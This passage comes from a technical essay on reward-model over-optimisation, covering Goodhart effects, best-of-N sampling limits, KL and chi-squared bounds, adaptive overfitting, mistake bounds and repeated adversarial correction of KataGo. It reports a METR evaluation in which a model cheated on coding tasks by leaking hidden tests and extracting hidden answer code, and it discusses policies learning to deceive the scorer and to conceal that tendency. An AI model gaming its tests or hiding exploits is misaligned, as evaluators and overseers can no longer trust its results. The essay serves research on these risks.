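A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution does. In the normal case, the correlation between goal and measure among the selected options falls towards zero, but the goal keeps improving, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign. They constructed the harmful case so that large discrepancies occur where the goal is low. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find that if a heavy-tailed error is independent of the goal and its tail is sufficiently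 heavier than the goal's, the goal falls back to its average before selection, so selecting is no better or worse than not selecting.

It is unclear which case applies to reward models. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models in 2024 and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also point out that a model with limited input length has finitely many inputs, so its scores are bounded and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. This bound is only mildly reassuring. In the million-response example, the discrepancy never exceeds 1.01, but the regret is still maximal because the one overrated response is also the worst.

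Step 4 is the weakest, because not knowing which case applies is not evidence for the harmful one. The remark about open directions makes the harmful case somewhat plausible, but this depends on the reward model overrating bad behaviour in those directions and on the optimiser reaching that behaviour.

As for step 5, a developer can sometimes calculate a safe limit on optimisation in advance. Best-of-n sampling makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the starting policy, so if the data come from that policy, the coverage ratio is at most n. The selected answers score at least as well under r̂ as the starting policy's answers do, so by the coverage bound, their true reward is at most (n + 1)ε lower than the starting policy's. With ε = 0.001 and n = 100, the loss cannot exceed about 0.1. The calculation requires an estimate of ε against the intended reward, which judges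 who share a bias cannot supply. Still, the safe limit depends on the data and the method, and it rises as the error falls. The premises of Maier and colleagues are a good reason not to assume that unlimited optimisation of an unexamined reward is safe, but they do not establish that every general-purpose system needs a limit, or where to set it.

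## Whether an optimiser behaves like an adversary

Premise 3 is that an optimiser searching for high learned reward can reach the inputs on which that reward is wrong. This is true by assumption in the million-response example, because the optimiser compares every response and keeps the highest-scoring one. Real optimisers evaluate only a tiny share of the possible responses, and they do not search specifically for errors in the reward.

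John_Maxwell made this objection in *The Goodhart Game* (2019), a post on LessWrong. An adversary in learning theory knows the true function and picks an input on which the learned one is wrong. A system that optimises a learned reward doesn't know the true function and picks an input because it scores well. The system may happen to pick an input it misjudges, but John_Maxwell sees little other resemblance. The post proposes a contest in which a program gets labelled data about a function, has to name an input with a high value, and is judged by its regret. The usual adversarial setting is an odd special case of this contest, in which someone has inspected the program and left it only two options, one chosen to deceive it. A program with more options can often do well just by naming the labelled input with the highest value.

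How much error a reward model can tolerate depends on whether it faces an adversary or an optimiser. Suppose one answer in ten is excellent, and r̂ scores half of the excellent ones too low. An adversary looking for an error can find one on every prompt. Best-of-N sampling with N = 100 fails only if it draws none of the excellent answers that r̂ scores correctly, which has a probability of 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent. Underestimates do little harm as long as some good answers are scored correctly, because only the chosen answer has to be right.

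### Why a search for high scores finds overestimates

The usual reply is that searching for high scores also selects for scores that are too high, whether or not anyone intends it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's worth.

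Picking the answer with the highest estimated reward can still be a good choice, even though the winner's curse makes the winning score too high. Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and r̂ adds independent normal error with the same mean and standard deviation. The top score among 100 answers then averages 3.55, and half of that is error. So r̂ overestimates the chosen answer's reward by about 1.77 on average, although its error averages zero over all answers. The chosen answer's true reward also averages 1.77, compared with 0 for a random answer and 2.51 for the answer an error-free scorer would pick.

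Anyone who knew the two standard deviations could halve every score, and the halved scores would be right on average even for the winners. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the general version of this correction in a proof. If each answer's score is its expected true reward given the comparisons, then any policy that relies on those scores earns an average true reward equal to its average score. Stronger search may then stop helping, but it cannot do harm. The result requires correct prior beliefs about rewards, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't guarantee. Still, it implies that finite data make strong search harmful only when the scores are also miscalibrated for the answers the search selects.

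### What best-of-N sampling can reach

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes best-of-N sampling as a Monte Carlo search, meaning that it finds high scores by drawing at random. Suppose r̂ wrongly scores a share p of the starting policy's answers above all the others. The search picks one of these whenever its N draws include at least one, which has probability

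1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.001, this probability is 1.6 per cent at N = 16 and 63 per cent at N = 1,000. An adversary who knew where the errors were would need only one try. In the million-response example, best-of-1,000 sampling finds the overrated response in only about one run in a thousand.

The same expression limits how much a flaw at the top of the scores can matter. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) ranks answers by score and compares two reward models that differ only in the true quality of their top-ranked share δ. The average true reward of the selected answers can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the reward's range. At N = 16, a flaw in the top 0.1 per cent therefore has very little effect on that average, so a trial run would hardly reveal it. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal it either, because they average over all ranks. A flaw in the top 1 per cent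 can matter much more at N = 64, where about 47 per cent of the selected answers come from that share.

### KL divergence as a search budget

Ranks also give the KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and the starting policy. Let u be an answer's rank, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Under the starting policy every rank is equally likely, while best-of-N sampling produces rank u with density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average of ln(N·u^(N−1)) over the selected answers. Since ln u averages −1/N for those answers, the result is

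KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is an upper bound in general. The true figure is lower if some answers are so common that the draws repeat them.

| N | Chance of picking a wrongly top-scored answer (p = 0.001) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.9 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 7.5 |

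In robust learning, the adversary may change an input by up to a fixed distance, however improbable the result. A KL budget limits improbability rather than distance. An answer with completely different wording uses none of the budget if the starting policy gives it just as often, but an ordinary answer with a string of odd characters in it may use a lot.

Kwa and colleagues used an attack that changes a text token by token to find sequences that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scores highly. Their best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the language model's own outputs. Its probability under that language model was around e^(−1340), so best-of-N sampling would practically never find such a sequence. A policy that produced the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 from the language model, and its average score would be only about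 0.02 higher.

But KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a policy makes a rare answer much more likely. If a policy raises an answer's probability from one in a million to 1 per cent and otherwise behaves as before, its KL divergence is just 0.08.

### When a KL limit protects

Whether an optimiser can exploit that gap depends on how quickly high scores become rare. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. For example, suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy raises that probability to 10/t by scaling up the probability of every such outcome equally. Scores above t then contribute more than 10 to the average however large t is, while the KL divergence approaches zero as t grows. Replacing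 10 with a larger number makes the average higher, and the divergence still approaches zero.

- With t = 1,000, the probability goes from one in a billion to 1 per cent. The average score rises by about 15, and the KL divergence is 0.15.
- With t = 1,000,000, the probability goes from 10^(−18) to one in 100,000. The average score again rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003.

If the scores were normal with standard deviation 1, the rise could be at most √(2·KL), which is 0.55 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. When the extreme scores are pure error, the heavy-tailed policy earns no more true reward than the starting policy. It is not much worse in this example either, because it still gives the usual answers at least 99 per cent of the time.

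Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, then true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks. Without independence, this can fail. Suppose 90 per cent of answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and r̂ scores them with normal error of standard deviation 0.1. The other 10 per cent are worthless, with a true reward of 0 and normal error of standard deviation 1. r̂ ranks a good answer above a worthless one 84 per cent of the time. Yet best-of-1,000 sampling picks a worthless answer more than 99 per cent of the time, because only worthless answers score far above 1. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that, with normal error, the search ends up at whichever level of true reward has the most variable error.

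Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why true reward can fall in experiments even though the open reward models they tested appear light-tailed. They also warn against simply capping the reward, since a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

Whether the error has a heavy or light tail determines only what happens in the limit. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, true reward began to fall before N = 512 in every setting with moderately to very heavy-tailed errors (Student's t with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom). With 30 degrees of freedom, the distribution is also formally heavy-tailed, but true reward was still rising at N = 512.

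Chi-squared divergence, which Khalaf and colleagues list among the remedies that researchers have tried, closes the gap left by KL. It is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² under the starting policy π₀. For the policy that gives a one-in-a-million answer 1 per cent of the time, it is about 100, compared with a KL divergence of 0.08. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns it into a bound on the reward model's error:

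average error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) · (root-mean-square error under π₀)

This holds for any pattern of error, including heavy tails, as long as the root-mean-square error is finite and known. For best-of-N sampling, 1 + χ² is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. With a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the bound is 0.03 at N = 16 and 0.22 at N = 1,000. Like pessimism, the limit also holds back rare answers that really are excellent.

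### Measured over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the best-known measurements. It replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model, so that the true reward of any answer could be checked, then trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels and optimised against them. As KL divergence grew, the gold score rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning reached and passed the peak at a higher KL divergence than best-of-N sampling did. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

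For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score follows the curve d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Whatever the constants, the curve returns to zero when the KL divergence is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

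As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N sampling can rise, fall and then rise again. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that for any bounded true reward, best-of-N sampling has at most one turning point, which seems too strong. Suppose the proxy reward ranks answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the only correct answers are those ranked between 0.5 and 0.9 and those in the top 0.01 per cent. Accuracy then peaks at 60 per cent at N = 3, falls to 1 per cent at N = 50 and reaches 99 per cent at N = 50,000. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker statement that accuracy changes direction no more often as N grows than it does as rank increases, which allows for this case.

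Recent experiments on language models give conflicting results on how common the decline is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small Llama model generate up to 512 answers to each question and let an open reward model choose among them. They also trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Poor predictions indicate an unusual answer, so they subtracted the prediction error from the score. This is a practical form of the pessimism described earlier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

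| Test | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | With the penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The collapse on BIG-Bench Hard is close to what an adversary would achieve. But ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best there, so this reward model was probably a poor guide to those questions from the start.

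Gui and colleagues tested four other reward models on GSM8K and MATH-500, with 256 answers per question from a Qwen model. When the reward models were given both question and answer, none of the eight accuracy curves had a statistically supported decline. When given only the answers, one model's accuracy on MATH-500 did decline, from a peak at N = 4 to 6 points lower at N = 256. In a wider set of public data, with 32 answers per prompt, failures at the top of the ranking were rare and all occurred in code generation.

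An optimiser can search further against a proxy trained on more data, though the gains come slowly. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold reward that best-of-N sampling reached for any N up to 8,192. This maximum grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Growth proportional to ln M fits the smallest proxy almost as well, but growth proportional to √M or M does not.

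Their theory gives a reason. If true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, and independent across answers, no method can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Let p be the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data contain no information about answers outside the comparisons. With p = 0.01, 600 comparisons support a KL budget of about 2.6, which best-of-N sampling reaches at N = 34. With 300,000 comparisons, the budget is 8.7, which it reaches at N of about 16,000. The independence assumption is severe because it means that judging one answer gives no information about similar ones.

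### When the optimiser studies the scorer

Unlike sampling, a capable agent can investigate how its work is scored. METR (2026), which tests AI systems, encountered this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks and estimates its 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that the model completes half the time.

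GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
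|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The top estimate is at least 24 times the bottom one, but that ratio exaggerates how much of the model's work was cheating, because the estimates depend heavily on a few long tasks. The scorer was also a set of tests rather than a learned reward. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

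Even so, the case weakens the objection that an optimiser lacks an adversary's knowledge. The model found a flaw by gathering information about the scorer and using it, not by random sampling. John_Maxwell's own post shows how knowledge can substitute for access to the truth. If one model is right 99 per cent of the time and another, with unrelated errors, is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the less accurate one is wrong in about 10 of every 11 cases where they disagree. A policy that understands a task better than its reward model does could likewise find the reward model's errors by looking at where they disagree.

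### Typical search and the worst case

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both average and extreme results. A robot policy proposed N short movements at a time, and the team used a physics simulator to choose among them by predicted progress and safety. The team deliberately added errors to the simulator, such as 10 centimetres of noise in the predicted positions of objects.

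Over all 60 tasks, raising N from 1 to 75 increased safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent for an accurate simulator. Safety violations fell from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent, whereas the accurate simulator cut them to 4.5 per cent. The errors therefore removed about half of the gain in completion and four-fifths of the gain in safety, but search still improved both measures. On some tasks, more search made results much worse. When the task was to hand over a can of soda, safe completion fell from 50 per cent at N = 5 to 10 per cent at N = 75. Khattar and colleagues picked such examples because they showed the effect, and tested each with ten attempts per setting.

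They also tried a rule that rejects every movement with a predicted violation. With noisy positions, an unsafe movement got past this rule in 95 decisions at N = 5 and 161 at N = 75, so an optimiser with fifteen times as many candidates made 1.7 times as many of these mistakes. Choosing randomly among the high-scoring candidates, with higher scores more likely to be chosen, reduced the harm from some errors. For a simulated arm that responded too weakly, it raised safe completion at N = 75 from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent.

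At these budgets, an ordinary search is much weaker than an adversary. It usually does some good, but it can do serious harm where a reward model's highest scores are unreliable. This supports premise 3 as a claim about what can happen, but not as a claim about every learned reward. We can't tell from these experiments what a much stronger search would do. Even the largest drew only tens of thousands of answers per prompt, and Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool of answers can rule out a decline at budgets larger than the pool.

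## Adaptive search against old data and with new labels

A search is adaptive if each step depends on the results of earlier steps. Reinforcement learning works this way, and so does a developer who looks at one reward model's test score before building the next. If the results keep coming from a fixed set of old judgements, the search gradually fits itself to chance features of that sample. If people judge what the search finds and the learner trains on these new labels, the search gives the learner examples of its own mistakes.

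### How 2,500 random guesses reach 65 per cent

In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 answers, coin tosses decide whether each answer is labeled good or bad, so nothing can predict the labels. An analyst makes 2,500 random guesses at the full list of labels and learns what share of the labels each guess matches. If a guess matches fewer than half, the analyst reverses all its entries. The analyst then predicts each label by a majority vote of the 2,500 guesses.

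1. A random guess matches 5,000 labels on average, with a standard deviation of 50. After the reversals, the average is about 5,040.
2. At any one label, each guess is therefore right with probability 0.504. On average 1,260 of the 2,500 votes are right, ten more than half.
3. The number of right votes has a standard deviation of 25, so ten votes are 0.4 standard deviations. The majority is right with a probability of about 65 per cent.

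On fresh labels the same vote scores 50 per cent. Each of the 2,500 earlier scores was probably within two points of the true value of 50 per cent. Only the vote's score on the old data is badly wrong, because the analyst used the earlier scores to build the vote, and that one adaptive step was enough to cause the error.

With k guesses and n labels, the vote's false advantage is about 0.32 · √(k/n). Keeping it below α takes about 0.1 · k/α² test labels, so the number of labels required grows in proportion to the number of guesses. The finite-class bound gives the same rate, because the reversals can produce up to 2^2500 different votes, and a guarantee for all of them requires a sample proportional to the logarithm of that number.

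Something similar happens in data-analysis competitions on Kaggle, where entrants can submit many models and see each one's score on a fixed test set. The organisers then score the final entries on unused data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) report in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that comparing the two sets of scores frequently reveals significant overfitting to the reused test set. A team that uses the same held-out judgements to pick its reward model, KL penalty and stopping point runs the same risk, even if nobody is trying to game the score.

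### Protecting a sample with noise

Dwork and colleagues studied what a data holder can do about this. The holder has n samples from a distribution, and an analyst asks for the averages of k functions over that distribution, choosing each function after seeing the earlier answers. Every answer should be within α of the true average.

Adding random noise to the answers makes each one slightly less accurate, but it makes the conclusion the analyst draws from all of them more accurate. If the holder in the coin-toss example adds noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points to each score, the analyst often misjudges which guesses to reverse, and the vote scores about 54 per cent instead of 65.

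The general argument uses differential privacy, a condition from research on confidential data. A procedure satisfies it if changing any one sample changes the probability of every outcome by at most a small factor. Anything the analyst computes from the procedure's outputs, including the next question, also satisfies the condition. No question can therefore depend much on any particular sample, so its sample average stays close to the true average.

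The amount of data this takes follows from a rough calculation:

1. One sample can shift an average by at most 1/n. Noise of size s hides that shift except for a leak of about 1/(ns).
2. Over k answers the leaks add up like the steps of a random walk, to about √k/(ns).
3. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved that if the total leak is at most α and the answers are within α of the sample averages, they are also within a constant times α of the true ones.
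4. Setting both the noise and the total leak to α gives √k/(nα) = α, or n = √k/α².

The table compares this with other methods for α = 0.1, leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors. The last row assumes that each sample is 100 bits.

| Questions and method | Samples needed | A million questions | A trillion questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, plain averages | log k/α² | 1,400 | 2,800 |
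| Adaptive, plain averages | k/α² | 100 million | 100 trillion |
| Adaptive, noisy averages | √k/α² | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Adaptive, slow method | √(log\|X\|) · log k/α³ | 115,000 | 230,000 |

Here |X| is the number of possible inputs. The slow method can answer nearly exponentially many questions, but its running time is at least proportional to |X|, which is about 10^30 for 100-bit inputs.

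No fast method can do much better than noisy averages if modern cryptography is sound. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that every fast method with n samples fails on some sequence of about n³ adaptive questions. In the proof, the analyst recovers the hidden samples one at a time, using about n² questions for each, and then asks a question for which those samples are unrepresentative. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) cut this to about n² questions, roughly the number that noisy averages can handle. Both results require the number of possible inputs to grow faster than any polynomial in n. If the samples have about n² bits each, even unlimited computing time does not help.

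The slow method's sample size is also close to the best possible. Lyu and Talwar (2024) proved in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* that it is necessary up to a factor of log(1/α) for methods whose answers are accurate on both the sample and the distribution. Without that condition, their lower bound is weaker by a factor of 1/α.

More samples may not be enough, however. *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (Dinur, Stemmer and colleagues, 2023) considers a data holder who knows the distribution completely but must compress this knowledge into a summary before the questions begin. Under the usual cryptographic assumptions, a fast method still fails if the summary takes up much less space than √k samples. A reward model is also a summary of limited size, although the theorem concerns questions about averages and an analyst designed to defeat the summary.

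### Why a visible reward model lacks this protection

The guarantee for noisy answers holds only if the analyst has no other access to the data. Ordinary reward-model training adds no such noise, so the fitted weights can depend heavily on single judgements. An optimiser can obtain the exact score of any answer, with no limit on the number of queries. If it also has the weights, it can calculate which change to an answer would raise the score fastest.

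A developer could instead train the reward model under differential privacy and then publish every weight. Anything an optimiser computed from the model would still be differentially private, so publishing the weights does not by itself remove the protection. But the protection applies only to averages over the distribution that supplied the data. In the million-response example, a noisy estimate of the reward model's average error would correctly be near zero, even though the optimised policy has the largest possible regret. Noise can stop a search from exploiting chance patterns in the sample, but it adds no judgements of answers missing from the sample.

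Noisy answers are more useful for the held-out judgements developers use to compare models. Dwork and colleagues also give a fast method that needs about r · log k/α² samples to answer k queries to within α over r adaptive rounds. A team that compares 1,000 candidates in each of ten rounds would need around 9,200 judgements for α = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. The method counts a round against its limit only when adaptivity causes overfitting, so a careful team might need fewer judgements.

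### At most 20 mistakes

With new labels, the search produces an answer, a judge labels it, and the learner uses the label before the search continues. Even if an adversary chooses every input and there is no data distribution, a simple learner makes at most 20 mistakes when the true rule is one of 2^20 candidates.

The learner keeps a list of all the rules that agree with the labels so far, and predicts by majority vote among them.

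1. If the vote is wrong, at least half of the listed rules were wrong. The learner deletes them.
2. The list starts with 2^20 rules, so after m mistakes it has at most 2^(20 − m) left.
3. The true rule always agrees with a true label, so it stays on the list. The list can therefore never fall below one rule, and m is at most 20.

This is the halving bound. It holds even if the learner never identifies the true rule, since the adversary may never ask about the inputs on which the remaining rules differ. The bound contradicts the strong conclusion for a learner that keeps receiving labels, because deviant extensions can cause at most 20 errors in total, however clever the search.

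The bound is less useful for large networks. A network with a billion 16-bit weights can represent up to 2^(16 billion) rules, so the bound allows 16 billion mistakes. Nobody could compute the majority vote over that many rules, and ordinary training on a corrected example might not remove half of the remaining errors.

### When corrections are false, late or too expensive

Step 3 uses the assumption that every label is true, and one false correction can delete the true rule. A more forgiving learner halves the weight of a mistaken rule instead of deleting it, and takes a weighted vote. Each time the vote disagrees with a label, at least half of the total weight is on rules that disagree with it, so the total falls to at most three-quarters of what it was. If f of these corrections are false, the true rule keeps a weight of at least 2^(−f). It follows that

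disagreements ≤ (20 + f) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 · (20 + f)

With five false corrections, the vote disagrees with the judge at most 60 times, so occasional mistakes are tolerable. But if a certain style of answer fools the judges every time, f keeps growing and the learner eventually reproduces their error. This seems most likely with strange outputs, which a strong search also tends to find.

Someone also has to notice the mistakes. If judges check a random 1 per cent of outputs, the learner makes up to 2,000 mistakes on average before it has received 20 corrections. Delayed updates also allow more mistakes. If a policy gives 10,000 answers between updates, one flaw can make all of them wrong, and the bound permits 20 such batches, or 200,000 bad answers.

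Finally, the developer has to be able to tolerate the early mistakes. The proof limits the number of mistakes but not their severity, and an adversary can cause the worst one first. Twenty bad drafts in a test environment do very little harm, but one irreversible action outside it may do more harm than the system does good. Developers can reduce this risk by having people judge plans or simulated actions before the system carries them out, provided the judges can foresee the consequences.

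### When there is no limit on mistakes

Some classes of rules let an adversary cause mistakes forever, even with perfect labels. Suppose each rule has a threshold between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" to every number above it. The adversary asks about 0.5 and declares the learner's prediction wrong. If the prediction was "yes", the threshold must be 0.5 or higher, and the adversary next asks about 0.75. If it was "no", the threshold must be below 0.5, and the adversary next asks about 0.25. The adversary can continue this way forever because each mistake only halves the interval of possible thresholds, so some threshold always fits all the labels so far.

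This class has a VC dimension of 1, and about 460 random examples are enough to learn any of its rules to within 1 per cent error with 99 per cent probability. So a class that is very easy to learn from random inputs can still be impossible to learn with a bounded number of mistakes when the inputs are chosen.

In 1988 Nick Littlestone found the quantity that determines the number of mistakes, the Littlestone dimension. It is the greatest depth d of a branching series of questions, where the next input depends on the previous label, such that each of the 2^d sequences of labels is possible under some rule in the class. An adversary can force d mistakes by always declaring the prediction wrong, and Littlestone gave a learner that never makes more than d. The dimension is at least the VC dimension, and for a finite class it is at most log₂ of the number of rules. It is infinite for thresholds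 on the real line.

Like mistakes in the thin wedges between linear rules, these mistakes may do little harm, unless the threshold separates, say, a safe dose from a lethal one. After 20 mistakes, the learner has located the threshold to within one part in a million, and finite precision would limit the number of mistakes.

Richer labels can also help. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features and judges report its exact value. Each labelled answer then gives a linear equation for the weights. The learner can mispredict the reward of a new answer only if that answer's features are not a linear combination of those of earlier answers, which can happen at most 20 times. In the million-response example, by contrast, each correction fixes only one response because the reward may take any value at any response.

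### Questions about nearby inputs

A learner can choose inputs itself and ask for their labels, rather than waiting for an adversary to expose its mistakes. Theorists call these requests membership queries. One query is enough to distinguish the two dictator rules.

Gourdeau and colleagues also examined learners that may ask only about inputs close to their training examples. For conjunctions under the uniform distribution, these local membership queries do not raise the number of adversarial flips a learner can withstand with a polynomial amount of data. The restriction to nearby inputs seems natural, because judges can probably assess a slight variation of a familiar answer more reliably than a bizarre one.

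The reason is that most nearby labels give a learner no new information. Suppose a rule requires 20 particular bits out of 1,000 to be 1, and a training string has only ten of them set to 1. An adversary that knows the rule can set the other ten to 1 and change the label to "yes". A learner that does not know the rule would have to find those ten among the 2.6 × 10²³ possible choices of ten bits, and every other choice gives "no".

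A stronger kind of question does help. In a local equivalence query, the learner presents its current rule and a training input, and asks whether the rule is right everywhere within a certain distance. If it is not, the learner receives an input on which it is wrong, with the true label. With 2^20 rules, the majority-vote learner can use such queries as follows:

1. Check the current vote around fresh random inputs.
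2. If a check finds an error, correct the vote. This happens at most 20 times, so at most 21 different votes ever come up.
3. Stop when a vote passes 765 checks in a row. A vote with an error-region risk above 1 per cent does so with a probability below 0.05 per cent.

With 99 per cent probability, the final vote has an error-region risk of at most 1 per cent after no more than 21 × 765 = 16,065 checks. This holds for every distribution, including those on which no passive learner succeeds. The number of checks doesn't include the work needed for each one, which must find an error whenever there is one within reach.

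The size of the region the checks cover also matters. Gourdeau and colleagues showed that if the checks cover even slightly less than the adversary's full range, many classes again have no robust learner that works for every distribution. A developer who tests a reward model with a weaker search than the one used in training faces a similar problem, because the tests may miss errors that the stronger search will find.

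### Is poor robustness only slow learning?

These results bear on a disagreement about how seriously to take the flaws of reward models. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that many plans for aligning AI depend on helper systems, such as reward models, that the main system can exploit. It rates the risk of exploitation as high because training rewards the main system for a high score, however it gets one. It acknowledges that people can correct a reward model during training, but warns that the main system may exploit the reward model faster than they can respond, or learn to fool them as well.

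The essay gives a 20 per cent chance that researchers solve robustness before AI transforms society, a 45 per cent chance that they do so afterwards, and a 35 per cent chance that they never do. It counts robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit a system to catastrophic effect, which is a modest standard. The essay calls these probabilities subjective, and they do not come from a model or a survey.

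The opposing view is that ordinary reward learning only needs a reward model that is right about the answers the current policy gives. When the policy discovers a flaw in the reward model, answers that exploit it appear among those that people judge. People mark them down, and the next version of the reward model scores them correctly. On this view, poor robustness only means that training takes more judgements. If larger models learn more from each judgement, the problem should shrink as models improve.

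This view is right about what the reward model has to do, and the halving bound shows that it can work in principle. But "more judgements" could mean 20 or a million. Suppose a flaw appears in every answer with a certain kind of false claim, in any of 2^20 styles. If one correction teaches the reward model to reject the claim in every style, the repair needs very little data. If each correction covers only one style, the policy can switch to another about a million times. Calling the problem sample efficiency leaves open which case applies, and that can determine whether the method is practical.

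The two sides also differ over how much harm a temporary flaw does. A policy that exploits one flaw after another may be merely useless, and developers would then have a strong commercial reason to fix it. Alternatively, rewards for exploiting the flaw may strengthen a general tendency to deceive the scorer, and later corrections may teach the policy to hide that tendency. The mistake bounds don't settle this, because they count the learner's errors as separate events with no lasting effect on the search.

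A developer can limit such effects by returning to an earlier version of the policy after each correction and repeating the training with the new reward model, so that the final policy has not gained from the flaws people caught in earlier reward models. This multiplies the amount of training and does not help with tasks whose results people cannot judge. The sample-efficiency view offers no obvious solution for those tasks, since more false labels would only make the learner more confident in the wrong verdict.

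### Nine rounds of correction in Go

Go meets all the conditions for repair unusually well. The rules determine who has won, so the labels are correct and every loss is visible, and losing a game does no harm. Even so, in 2022 researchers trained an attacker that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97 per cent of games. The attacker led KataGo to misjudge the safety of a large ring of stones, then captured it. Human amateurs can easily learn to see the danger.

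Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether repeated correction removes the weakness. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to the program's training, and the resulting program never lost to the original attacker. The team then trained new attackers against it.

They also ran nine rounds of their own. In each round, KataGo trained partly on games against the latest attacker until its results stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The table gives results for both defences. A visit is one step of the search KataGo runs before each move, and KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits.

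| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

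From the corrections, each version quickly learned to beat the previous attacker in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits, and it also beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But the new attackers won with slightly different rings, which look much the same to a person. The newly trained attacker used less than 5 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, and ring attacks beat that too.

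So true labels and harmless failures are not enough if the learner generalizes too narrowly from each correction. This counts against the assumption that further feedback will repair a reward model with reasonable effort. The set-up also resembles policy training fairly closely, since each attacker learns by trial and error to beat a frozen opponent, much as a policy learns to score well with a frozen reward model.

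This evidence does not show that repair never works. Nine rounds are not many, and the defended programs became harder to beat when they searched more. The attackers were also free to play in bizarre ways, whereas developers usually penalise a policy for moving far from its starting point. Wu and colleagues' results with paraphrases suggest that a language model may generalise from a correction better than a Go program that has seen only Go positions. However, the FAR.AI essay cites 2022 work in which language models remained exploitable after significant adversarial training.

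### Repairing a reward where the optimiser exploits it

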